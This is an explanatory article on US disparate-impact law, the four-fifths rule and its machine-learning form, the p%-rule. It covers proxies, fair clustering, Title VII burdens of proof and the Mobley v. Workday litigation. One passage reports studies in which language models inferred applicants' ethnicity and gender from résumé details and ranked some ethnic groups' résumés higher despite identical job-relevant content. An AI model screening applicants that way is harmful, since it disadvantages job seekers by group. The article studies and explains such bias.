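# Disparate Impact and the p%-Rule in Machine Learning

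## How a neutral rule can produce unequal results

In United States discrimination law, a rule has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone in the same way and doesn't mention race, sex or any similar characteristic, but still disadvantages one group much more than another. Such a rule may still be lawful if, for example, an employer can justify it by the needs of the job. Machine-learning researchers use the p%-rule to detect the unequal effect. The test compares the rates at which two groups receive a favourable outcome, such as a job or a loan, and requires the lower rate to be at least p percent of the higher one.

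*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned the ratio that employment enforcement agencies call the four-fifths rule into a formal definition for data sets. *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to clustering, which sorts objects into groups of similar ones and has no favourable outcome to count.

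### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that is not supposed to affect a person's outcome. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of it. An employer does this openly by requiring men to be 5 feet 8 inches tall and women 5 feet 5 inches. An employer with a single height rule also does it by making exceptions only for white applicants, as did a trucking company described in *CM-621 Height & Weight Requirements*, a manual for investigators at the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Disparate impact can occur even when a rule is applied to everyone in the same way. Alabama once required all its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall. According to national figures cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), this minimum would exclude 33.29% of women and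 1.28% of men. The challenge to the rule did not rest on a claim that Alabama had meant to exclude women.

The doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Its place in federal enforcement is now uncertain. By October 2026, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

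### One thousand applicants

Suppose an employer receives 800 applications from group A and 200 from group B. The employer selects 400 people from group A and 60 from group B.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Group B | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 460 | 46% |

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. Counts alone would mislead here because group A has most of the applicants, so it would also have most of the successful ones under almost any even-handed procedure. Selection rates account for this difference in group size. If group B had matched group A's 50% rate, 100 of its members would have been selected, 40 more than actually were.

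Now let a computer program do the selecting. A *classifier* is a function that takes the known facts about a person, the *features*, and returns one of a fixed set of answers, in this case "select" or "reject". Classifiers commonly work in two steps. They compute a *score*, a single number that summarises the features, and then compare it with a cut-off, the *threshold*:

$$\hat{Y} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ r(x) > t, \qquad \hat{Y} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

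Here $x$ stands for the features, $r(x)$ for the score, $t$ for the threshold and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, with 1 meaning "select". A score can be as simple as the body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses this example with a threshold of 30 to separate people at risk of diabetes from the rest. More often the score is an estimated probability, such as the probability that an applicant would do the job well. If a wrong selection and a wrong rejection are equally bad for the employer, the best threshold is one half, which gives the fewest errors. If a bad hire is worse than a missed good one, the threshold should be higher.

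A single threshold for everyone is neutral in the same sense as Alabama's height minimum. If half of group A and 30% of group B score above it, it produces the unequal selection rates shown in the table.

A *label* is the recorded answer for a past case, such as "this borrower repaid" or "that employee did well." Some texts, including the textbook, also use the word for the classifier's output, but "prediction" is less confusing. *Supervised learning* is the standard way to build a classifier from labels. A programmer supplies many past cases, each with its features and label, and an algorithm looks for a score and threshold that reproduce the labels well and can then classify new cases.

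A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose true label is positive, regardless of what the classifier predicts. The table gives selection rates but not base rates, and the same selection rates can occur with different base rates. If half of group A and 30% of group B would do the job well, a classifier that made no mistakes would produce exactly these selection rates. If instead half of each group would do the job well, group B contains 100 good candidates, and the employer has turned away at least 40 of them.

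Recorded labels may also be poor measures of the outcome that matters. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) describe a health-risk tool that covered roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. The tool used the predicted cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients face more barriers to care and generally spend less on it, so the tool understated their need. They made up 17.7% of the patients it selected for extra help. In a 2019 study of the tool, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would be 46.5% without the bias. Predicting cost, a seemingly neutral aim, was enough to produce this gap.

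### Why deleting the sensitive attribute may not help

Removing the group column from the data, a remedy known as *fairness through unawareness*, does not change the results if the classifier never used the column. The same applicants still clear the threshold, 400 from group A and 60 from group B.

Suppose the applicants take a test and the two groups do equally well. In each group, 30% score 70 or more, and another 20% score between 60 and 69. In the past, managers hired members of group A who scored at least 60, but hired members of group B only if they scored at least 70. A classifier trained on those decisions, with the group column available, will reproduce this double standard, which is disparate treatment, and select 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

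Then someone deletes the column. The data still record whether each applicant belongs to a certain sports club, and at every level of test marks nine in ten members of group A belong to it, against one in ten members of group B. If the retrained classifier gives club members the lower cut-off, the selection rates become

$$\text{A: } 30\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 48\%, \qquad \text{B: } 30\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 32\%.$$

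The program now selects 384 people from group A and 64 from group B. The deletion has narrowed the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 16. If club membership had matched the group exactly, the gap would have stayed at 20 points.

A feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute is a *proxy* for it. Height, for example, is a proxy for sex. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of geographic location, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a résumé and a person's browsing history. When past decisions were unfair, a learning algorithm can match them more closely by using such features. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) observe in *Fairness Constraints* that a system trained on decisions that treated a group unfairly may carry the unfairness forward even without access to the sensitive attribute.

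Features can together reveal a person's group even if none is as revealing as the sports club. In the textbook's example, visits to Pinterest had only a small correlation with being female, far too small to identify anyone's gender, but a browsing history contains many clues of that size. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the two groups' averages differ by only 0.2, and the features are independent within each group. Adding up $n$ such features multiplies the difference between the averages by $n$ but the standard deviation by only $\sqrt{n}$, so the average totals of the two groups lie $0.2\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations apart. If the groups are equal in size, guessing each person's group from which side of the midpoint their total falls on gives the following results.

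| Number of features | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

Real features overlap, so adding more of them improves predictions of the sensitive attribute more slowly than if they were independent. But in a large data set the sensitive attribute is usually redundant given the other features, and *Classification* concludes that a classifier trained without it will be essentially equivalent to one trained with it.

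Experiments on résumés show the effect in current language models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnicities and two genders, then asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. They scored the guesses by F1, which is 1 when a model finds every member of a category and assigns no one to it wrongly. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, but gender took more information. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 0.47 for gender from languages only, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

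The researchers also had 18 models judge the résumés. Although the job-relevant content was the same in every variant, the versions with Chinese male markers most often ranked highest, and those with Malay and Indian markers tended to rank near the bottom. In a further test, the résumés differed only in the stated language, and the jobs required no particular language. All four models in that test most often preferred the Chinese-associated version. A reasonable view that a robotics club, for example, is relevant experience could explain some of the first result but not the second. The markers were deliberate stereotypes, so the experiment measures how susceptible the models are to them and does not estimate how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

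Names, which employers commonly redact, can reveal less about an applicant's race or ethnicity than the rest of the application. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), four language models identified Black applicants as Black in 45.8% of answers when given just an honorific and a name, and in at least 98.5% when given the full record, including affiliations and languages. Arab names were far more revealing, and the models identified Arab applicants in 93.5% of answers without the full record.

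Deleting the group attribute sometimes works, because a short list of hand-picked features may contain no good stand-in for the group. In the example, if the sports club is removed and only test marks remain, any single cut-off selects the same share of both groups. *Classification* warns that deletion can do harm even then. For example, the right medication sometimes depends on race where race correlates with an underlying cause.

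The same table of 400 and 60 can therefore come from a real difference in scores under one threshold or from a hidden double standard applied through proxies. Feldman and colleagues treat this distinction as irrelevant to detecting disparate impact. On their reading of *Griggs*, it makes no difference whether a decision-maker uses the sensitive attribute itself or proxies with the same effect. A test for disparate impact needs only each person's group and outcome.

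### Tasks without labels

The ratio compares selection rates, which, unlike base rates or error rates, can be calculated without true labels. This helps to explain why it seemed easy to apply in other settings. In *unsupervised learning*, the algorithm receives only features, with no labels, and looks for structure in them. Clustering is the most familiar task of this kind. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that fairness is harder to evaluate without labels, since nobody can check whether the algorithm makes more mistakes about one group than about another.

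A selection rate also requires an outcome that counts as favourable. Suppose the employer has made no decision yet and asks a program to divide the 1,000 applicants into two clusters of similar résumés. Cluster 1 contains 400 people from group A and 60 from group B. Cluster 2 contains the remaining 400 from group A and 140 from group B. If the employer interviews cluster 1, the selection rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B, so group B is worse off. If the employer interviews cluster 2, the rates are 50% and 70%, so group A is worse off. If the clusters only determine which of two equally good recruiters reads a résumé, it is hard to say that anyone is worse off. The clusters are the same in all three cases, so whether they have an unequal impact, and on whom, depends on how the employer uses them.

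Clusters matter because they are often used in later decisions. Chierichetti and colleagues note that engineers often add each person's cluster number to the data as a feature, so a cluster in which groups are unevenly represented can act as a proxy for group membership in a later decision. They therefore asked that every cluster contain the groups in roughly equal representation, whatever the clusters are used for. *Whither Fair Clustering?* (2020) found that most work on fair clustering took this approach, interpreting disparate impact as a demand for proportional representation, and judged that this work reflected a much narrower range of values than research on supervised learning.

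*Fair Labeled Clustering* (2022) offers another reading of the problem, in which a company clusters its customers and sends each cluster different advertisements, some with better deals than others. Once the company has rated the offers as mediocre, good or excellent, there is again a favourable outcome, and the company can check how each group fares across the ratings. An individual cluster can be however lopsided, provided that the groups are balanced within each rating.

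## What the disparate-impact standard requires in law

If an employer's software selects 50% of one group and 30% of another, those figures alone do not establish a violation of United States law. A court would also ask what caused the gap and whether the employer had a good enough reason for it. Most of the rules about who has to prove what came from a dispute over jobs at a power station in North Carolina.

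### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power's Dan River Steam Station had five departments and 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined Black workers to the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. From 1955 it required a high-school diploma for anyone starting in a department other than Labor. When it dropped the racial restriction in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to people transferring out of Labor.

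Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. On the day it took effect, 2 July 1965, the company added two aptitude tests for new employees outside Labor. From that September, existing employees without a diploma could transfer if they passed the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

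Thirteen of the Black employees sued the company. Their evidence of unequal effect came from two outside sources rather than from a count of rejections at Dan River. The 1960 census showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with fewer than 20% of Black men. An earlier EEOC decision concerned a set of tests that included the two the company used, which 58% of white candidates had passed, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

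The evidence on whether the requirements were useful came from the company's own workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs well and winning promotion. Between July 1965 and November 1966, non-graduates made up almost the same share of promoted white employees as of the white workforce, which is what one would expect if a diploma made no difference. A company vice president testified that the requirements were meant to improve the workforce generally, but nobody had studied whether they did.

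The court of appeals found no racial purpose behind the requirements and upheld them. In 1971 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. In its opinion, included in Open Casebook's *Disparate Impact*, the Court accepted that the company may have meant no harm, and noted that it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But the Court held that Title VII also forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer may not keep a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless it can show that the requirement is related to job performance, which Duke Power could not do.

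The Court also made clear that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, or require employers to prefer a less qualified applicant from a minority. Employers may still use tests, provided they "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The p%-rule resembles the census and test figures in *Griggs*, but nothing in it corresponds to the promotion records, which caused the company's defence to fail.

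### Who has to prove what

*Griggs* made the employer justify its requirement. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court lightened that burden. An employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers suing had to persuade the court that the justification was wrong. Congress undid this part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. The rules, in subsection (k) of the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*, depend on the word "demonstrate", which in Title VII means both producing the evidence and persuading the court.

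The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". Title VII doesn't specify how large the disparity must be, though the EEOC's selection guidelines provide the four-fifths rule as a rough guide.

A plaintiff must generally identify the practice that caused a disparity, not just show lopsided results. From 1986 to 1990 Joe's Stone Crab, a restaurant in Miami Beach, hired 108 men and no women to serve food. A trial court found disparate impact, but in 2000 a federal appeals court set that finding aside because it could find no neutral practice that had produced the all-male staff. The judges thought the facts might point to intentional discrimination and told the trial court to reconsider that claim. Congress made an exception to the requirement to identify a specific practice. If the plaintiff shows that the elements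 of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

The burden then passes to the employer to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with ...", a defence known as *business necessity*. Title VII does not define the phrase, and courts have differed on how strictly to read it. An employer does not need this defence if it shows that the practice did not cause the disparity. It cannot use the defence to excuse intentional discrimination.

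Even a practice that passes this test can be unlawful if the plaintiff demonstrates a *less discriminatory alternative* and the employer refuses to adopt it. Congress defined the concept only by reference to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. According to the summary accompanying the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the alternative must be available, have less disparate impact and still serve the employer's legitimate needs. In the Alabama prison case, for example, the state defended its height and weight minimums as a way of getting strong guards, and the Court replied that the state could test applicants' strength directly.

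This last step has had little practical effect. King and Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, conclude that giving plaintiffs the burden of identifying alternatives has not led employers to adopt them. They observe that well-meaning employers hesitate to adopt alternatives on their own because the same laws prohibit reverse discrimination. Plaintiffs, as outsiders, have to design a selection method for a company and show that it would work there, which usually requires data that only the company holds.

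### The hiring example in court

In the earlier example, the employer had 1,000 applicants and hired 400 people from group A and 60 from group B. Suppose software screened the applications and managers then interviewed the applicants who passed.

| | Applicants | Passed by software | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 480 (60%) | 400 (83% of those interviewed) |
| Group B | 200 | 120 (60%) | 60 (50% of those interviewed) |

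A rejected member of group B who sued over the software would lose on these figures, because the software passed the same share of each group. The plaintiff would need to challenge the interview, where the disparity arose, but the overall selection rates of 50% and 30% don't show which step produced it.

Suppose there were no interviews and the software chose the 400 and the 60 itself. The plaintiff can name the software as the practice. The employer might reply that a program that weighs hundreds of features is hundreds of practices, and that the plaintiff must say which of them caused the disparity. If the features interact too closely for anyone to isolate their effects, the plaintiff has a natural argument for using the exception to treat the program as one practice.

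To establish business necessity, the employer must show that the scores are related to performance in this particular job. A high accuracy figure may not show this. If the labels in the training data record whom managers hired in the past, an accurate program predicts managers' choices, which may have included the double standard described earlier. The employer would have better evidence if it followed the people it hired and checked whether those with higher scores did better work. In 2023 the EEOC published guidance on selection by algorithm, but it covered only how to measure the disparity and expressly did not address whether a tool is a valid measure of job-related traits.

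Suppose the employer succeeds because test marks, which do predict performance, account for much of the score. The program also uses sports club membership, which accounts for the whole gap between the groups. The plaintiff proposes ranking applicants by marks alone. Since the two groups do equally well on the test, filling the same 460 places would take 46% of each group, 368 people from group A and 92 from group B. If marks alone predict performance as well as the full score does, the employer must adopt the alternative or lose the case.

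An employer may not bring the selection rates together by lowering the cut-off for group B. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII also does not require an employer to give a group preferential treatment because that group's numbers are out of balance.

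### Where the standard applies

Many hiring programs only rank or rate applicants and leave the decision to a recruiter, but the disparate-impact doctrine can still apply to them. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a Black employee had sought four promotions that went to white colleagues, and the bank's supervisors had relied on their own judgement without formal criteria. The Supreme Court held unanimously that employees can challenge subjective and discretionary practices, as well as standardised tests, for their effects. Four justices worried that employers would adopt quotas because it is hard to prove the validity of a supervisor's judgement, and they wanted the burden of proof to stay with the employee. The Court adopted their view of the burden a year later in *Wards Cove*, but Congress then rejected it.

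Disability law also allows disparate-impact claims, and age law allows a weaker kind. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, gave proportionately larger pay rises to police officers with less than five years' service, who tended to be younger. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it ruled against the older officers. The Act lets an employer rely on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Court found Jackson's wish to match the pay of nearby forces reasonable. The city did not have to show that its plan was necessary or that no less unequal plan would have worked.

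The leading housing case is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit alleged that the state had steered tax credits for low-income housing towards mostly Black inner-city areas and away from white suburbs. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but Justice Kennedy's opinion limited them. A claim based on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that caused it, and policies are unlawful only if they are "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", a phrase from *Griggs*.

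A plaintiff bringing an equal protection claim under the Constitution must prove a discriminatory purpose, which a disparate-impact claim under Title VII does not require. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the District of Columbia police had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a disproportionate effect does not by itself violate equal protection. A public employer can therefore violate Title VII with a test that the Constitution permits.

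European Union law has a similar concept called *indirect discrimination*. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers neutral practices that "would put" people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, so a claimant can sometimes succeed without statistics on actual outcomes. Once the facts suggest discrimination, the defendant must show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A practice isn't necessary if a milder option would achieve the aim, so the defendant must prove much of what Title VII requires the plaintiff to prove in its third step. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had tried to stop tampering by mounting its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, while it mounted them below two metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court to examine whether less burdensome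 measures would have protected the meters.

### The argument over the doctrine

The original argument for the doctrine is that neutral rules can preserve the results of old discrimination even when nobody bears further ill will. Duke Power's Black employees had attended segregated and inferior schools, and the company had only just stopped barring them from its better jobs. A diploma requirement would keep them where they were. Chief Justice Burger compared such an opportunity to the offer of milk in the fable of the stork and the fox, which is worthless to a guest who cannot drink from the dish. In *Inclusive Communities*, Kennedy added that looking at effects can reveal unconscious prejudice and deliberately disguised hostility where a claim of disparate treatment would fail for lack of proof.

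The fullest official statement of the opposing case is Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. The order says the law should guarantee "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" and treat people as individuals. It describes disparate-impact liability as a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. It argues that businesses can protect themselves only by considering race and engaging in racial balancing, so the doctrine causes the discrimination that civil rights law exists to prevent. It also argues that employers give up useful tests, which hurts applicants who would have done well on them. The order concludes that the doctrine violates the Constitution.

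The economist Thomas Sowell, another critic, argues that it is a fallacy to assume that unequal outcomes result from discrimination. In 2013 a federal judge, Roger Titus, rejected an EEOC case against an employer's criminal-record and credit checks. Titus complained that such cases force employers either to ignore an applicant's record and answer for what that employee later does, or to consider the record and face the EEOC.

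Under Title VII as Congress wrote it, a plaintiff must trace the disparity to a practice, and the employer may then justify that practice. "Near insurmountable presumption" is therefore a poor description of the statute. The EEOC could not identify such a practice even with 108 men and no women. Sowell's point is sound, but it doesn't refute the doctrine either, because a court can find that a diploma requirement is useless for the job without deciding why fewer Black men had diplomas.

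The worry about incentives is harder to answer. Proving that a test is job-related takes time and money, and some employers may find it cheaper to select groups at equal rates, regardless of the law on preferences. The four justices in *Watson* feared this too. The order gives no figures on how often it happens. King and Wang describe the opposite pressure, where employers leave a disparity alone for fear of a reverse-discrimination claim.

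### What can still be enforced

The executive order directs federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of all statutes and regulations to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability, and it names Title VII's provision on unlawful employment practices. It gave the Attorney General and the head of the EEOC 45 days to review pending investigations and lawsuits that rely on disparate impact, and gave agencies 90 days to review existing court orders and settlements. It also directed the Attorney General to begin repealing the disparate-impact rules that agencies had made under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

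The Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules in December 2025. The Transportation, Education and Health departments and the Federal Trade Commission made their own withdrawals in 2026, in addition to the EEOC's proposal on its hiring guidelines.

A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so Title VII still contains the three steps. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC but can sue even if the agency declines to act. Age and disability claims work in broadly the same way, and tenants and home buyers can sue under the Fair Housing Act. These people lose a public agency with the power to investigate and demand records. The change is greater under Title VI, because private individuals have been unable to sue over its disparate-impact rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). When an agency repeals its rules, nobody else can enforce them.

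Several states now apply their discrimination laws explicitly to software. Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, extend the state's employment rules to automated-decision systems. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested a system for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

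New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios each year and to publish the results, but it sets no ratio that a tool has to reach. Penalties run up to $1,500 a day for each violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective.

These state and local rules may face a federal challenge. Under the executive order, the Attorney General must determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability, or whether such laws have constitutional defects.

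### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched test of the doctrine on hiring software is a private lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed against Workday in February 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. Every application failed, some within hours. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce those employers' biases, which Workday disputes. The plaintiffs also point out that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race.

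Workday sells software and does not employ the people it screens, so the court first had to decide whether Title VII applied to it. According to Akin Gump's summary, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but that it could plausibly be an "agent" of employers who had delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The EEOC had backed Mobley, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim and let the disparate-impact claims continue.

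In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which workers with similar claims can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone and that employers decide what to do with the results. Lin replied that the claim required the software only to take part in the decision, not to reject people by itself. In Lin's view, whether the system disadvantages people over 40 was a question with the same answer for everyone in the group.

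In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law (HR Dive, 2026), disagreeing with two federal appeals courts that had limited such claims to employees. Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. In June, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday designs and runs its tools in the state. The same decision removed one race-based disparate-impact claim and a claim about Workday's own hiring (HR Dive, 2026).

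Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But in another ruling against the plaintiffs, the court held that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, according to a June entry in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs therefore cannot see the data and will have to establish any disparity from other records.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the arguments from the two filings. Workday contends that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The features came from two companies, and each customer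 decides whether to switch them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not record it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

All of this concerns the plaintiff's first burden. The parties are still disputing which practice is at issue, whom it affected and whether it caused a disparity. No court has yet considered whether the tools are job-related or whether a less discriminatory version exists.

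One of Workday's arguments about causation is that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This does weaken any inference from the rejections themselves, since most applications fail anyway. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday's recruiting system made about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer, whether or not the software is biased. It would be more informative to compare the progress of older and younger applicants at employers with the feature on and at similar employers with it off, but that requires applicants' ages or a reliable estimate of them. Lin is due to hear both of Workday's challenges on 9 March 2027.

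## The four-fifths rule and the p%-rule

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity a plaintiff must show, so federal agencies needed a figure they could apply to thousands of employers without a trial. In 1971, California's fair employment agency had assembled a panel of 32 professionals, which settled on 80%. In 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted the same figure in their joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

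### What the 1978 rule requires

The four-fifths rule is in section 4D of the Guidelines, reprinted in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010). An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. The agencies generally regard a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, which is the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, and a result above four-fifths as no such evidence. The result of the division is the *impact ratio*. In the earlier hiring example, where the employer selected 400 of 800 applicants from group A and 60 of 200 from group B, it is

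$$\frac{60/200}{400/800} = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.6.$$

The employer fails the four-fifths rule. If it still hires 400 people from group A, it needs to hire 80 from group B to pass, because 80 out of 200 is 40%, which is four-fifths of 50%. That is 20 more than it hired and 20 fewer than equal rates would give. The employer could also pass without hiring more people from group B, by cutting its hires from group A to 300. If the number of jobs stays at 460, moving 17 of them from group A to group B is enough. All three changes bring the ratio to about four-fifths, but the total number of people hired would be 480, 360 and 460 respectively.

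Under the Guidelines, an employer with a ratio of 0.6 should change the procedure or *validate* it, which usually involves showing that the results are related to job performance. The ratio doesn't mean that the employer has broken the law. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which the agencies wrote to clarify the Guidelines, denies that the rule tolerates discrimination of up to 20% and describes the rule as a basis for an initial inference and for asking the employer for more information. Courts have treated it as a rule of thumb, and a plaintiff who relies on it still faces the rest of the three-step burden.

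Section 4D also contains exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance, or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicants from one group atypical. The agencies also expect employers to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group. If a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the employer's lack of records.

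### From four-fifths to p

The p%-rule keeps the division and leaves out the exceptions. Zafar and colleagues, who took the 80% version from a 2005 manual on adverse impact by Dan Biddle, wrote the general rule as a condition on a classifier. In the notation used earlier, with $\hat{Y} = 1$ meaning "select", it is

$$\min\left(\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)},\ \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)}\right) \geq \frac{p}{100}.$$

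Here $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)$ is the selection rate of group A. The two fractions are reciprocals, and the rule uses the smaller one. In the hiring example the fractions are 1.67 and 0.6, so the employer satisfies the 60%-rule but no stricter p%-rule.

Taking the minimum of the two ratios makes the rule symmetric. Feldman and colleagues had designated one group in advance as protected and divided its selection rate by the other group's. If B is the protected group, a program that selects 50% of B and 30% of A has a ratio of 1.67 and passes their version. It fails the symmetric 80%-rule, where its ratio is 0.6. It would also fail the four-fifths rule, because the agencies compare every group's rate with the highest group's rate. Title VII protects men and white people as well as women and minorities, so the symmetric version is closer to the statute.

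With more than two groups, the p%-rule and the four-fifths rule can give different answers. Zafar and colleagues compare the people who have a given attribute value with everyone who does not. Suppose three groups of equal size have selection rates of 50%, 39% and 30%. The middle group's rate is 0.78 of the highest, which fails the four-fifths rule. But it is 0.975 of the other two groups' combined rate of 40%, so the middle group is close to parity on Zafar and colleagues' comparison.

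A programmer can also choose $p$. At 100 the rule requires equal selection rates, a condition called demographic parity, and at 0 it requires nothing. Researchers can vary $p$ to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses as the requirement tightens. No value is inherently correct, and 80 is prominent because the agencies use it.

The larger change is that machine learning often treats the ratio as the final test, whereas employment law uses it to start an inquiry. Under the Guidelines, an employer can still defend a test with a ratio of 0.6, and may still have to defend one with a ratio of 0.9. An algorithm that has to satisfy the 80%-rule rejects a classifier at 79% and accepts one at 81%, regardless of why the groups' selection rates differ.

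### Where the ratio misleads

The exceptions in section 4D exist because the ratio behaves badly in some ordinary situations.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 against 2 of 5 | 0.625 | Fails | 0.5 |
| 48% against 50%, with 100,000 people in each group | 0.96 | Passes | 8.9 |
| 98% against 99.5%, with 1,000 people in each group | 0.985 | Passes | 3.0 |
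| 1% against 2%, with 1,000 people in each group | 0.5 | Fails | 1.8 |

The last column shows the other measure that courts use, a test of *statistical significance*, which compares the actual result with what a lottery would have produced. Suppose the employer in the hiring example had drawn its 460 hires at random. Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants, so it would receive 92 places on average, with a standard deviation (the typical variation between draws) of about 6.3 places. Group B actually received 60, which is 32 fewer than expected, or about five standard deviations below the average. A shortfall that large would occur less than once in a million draws.

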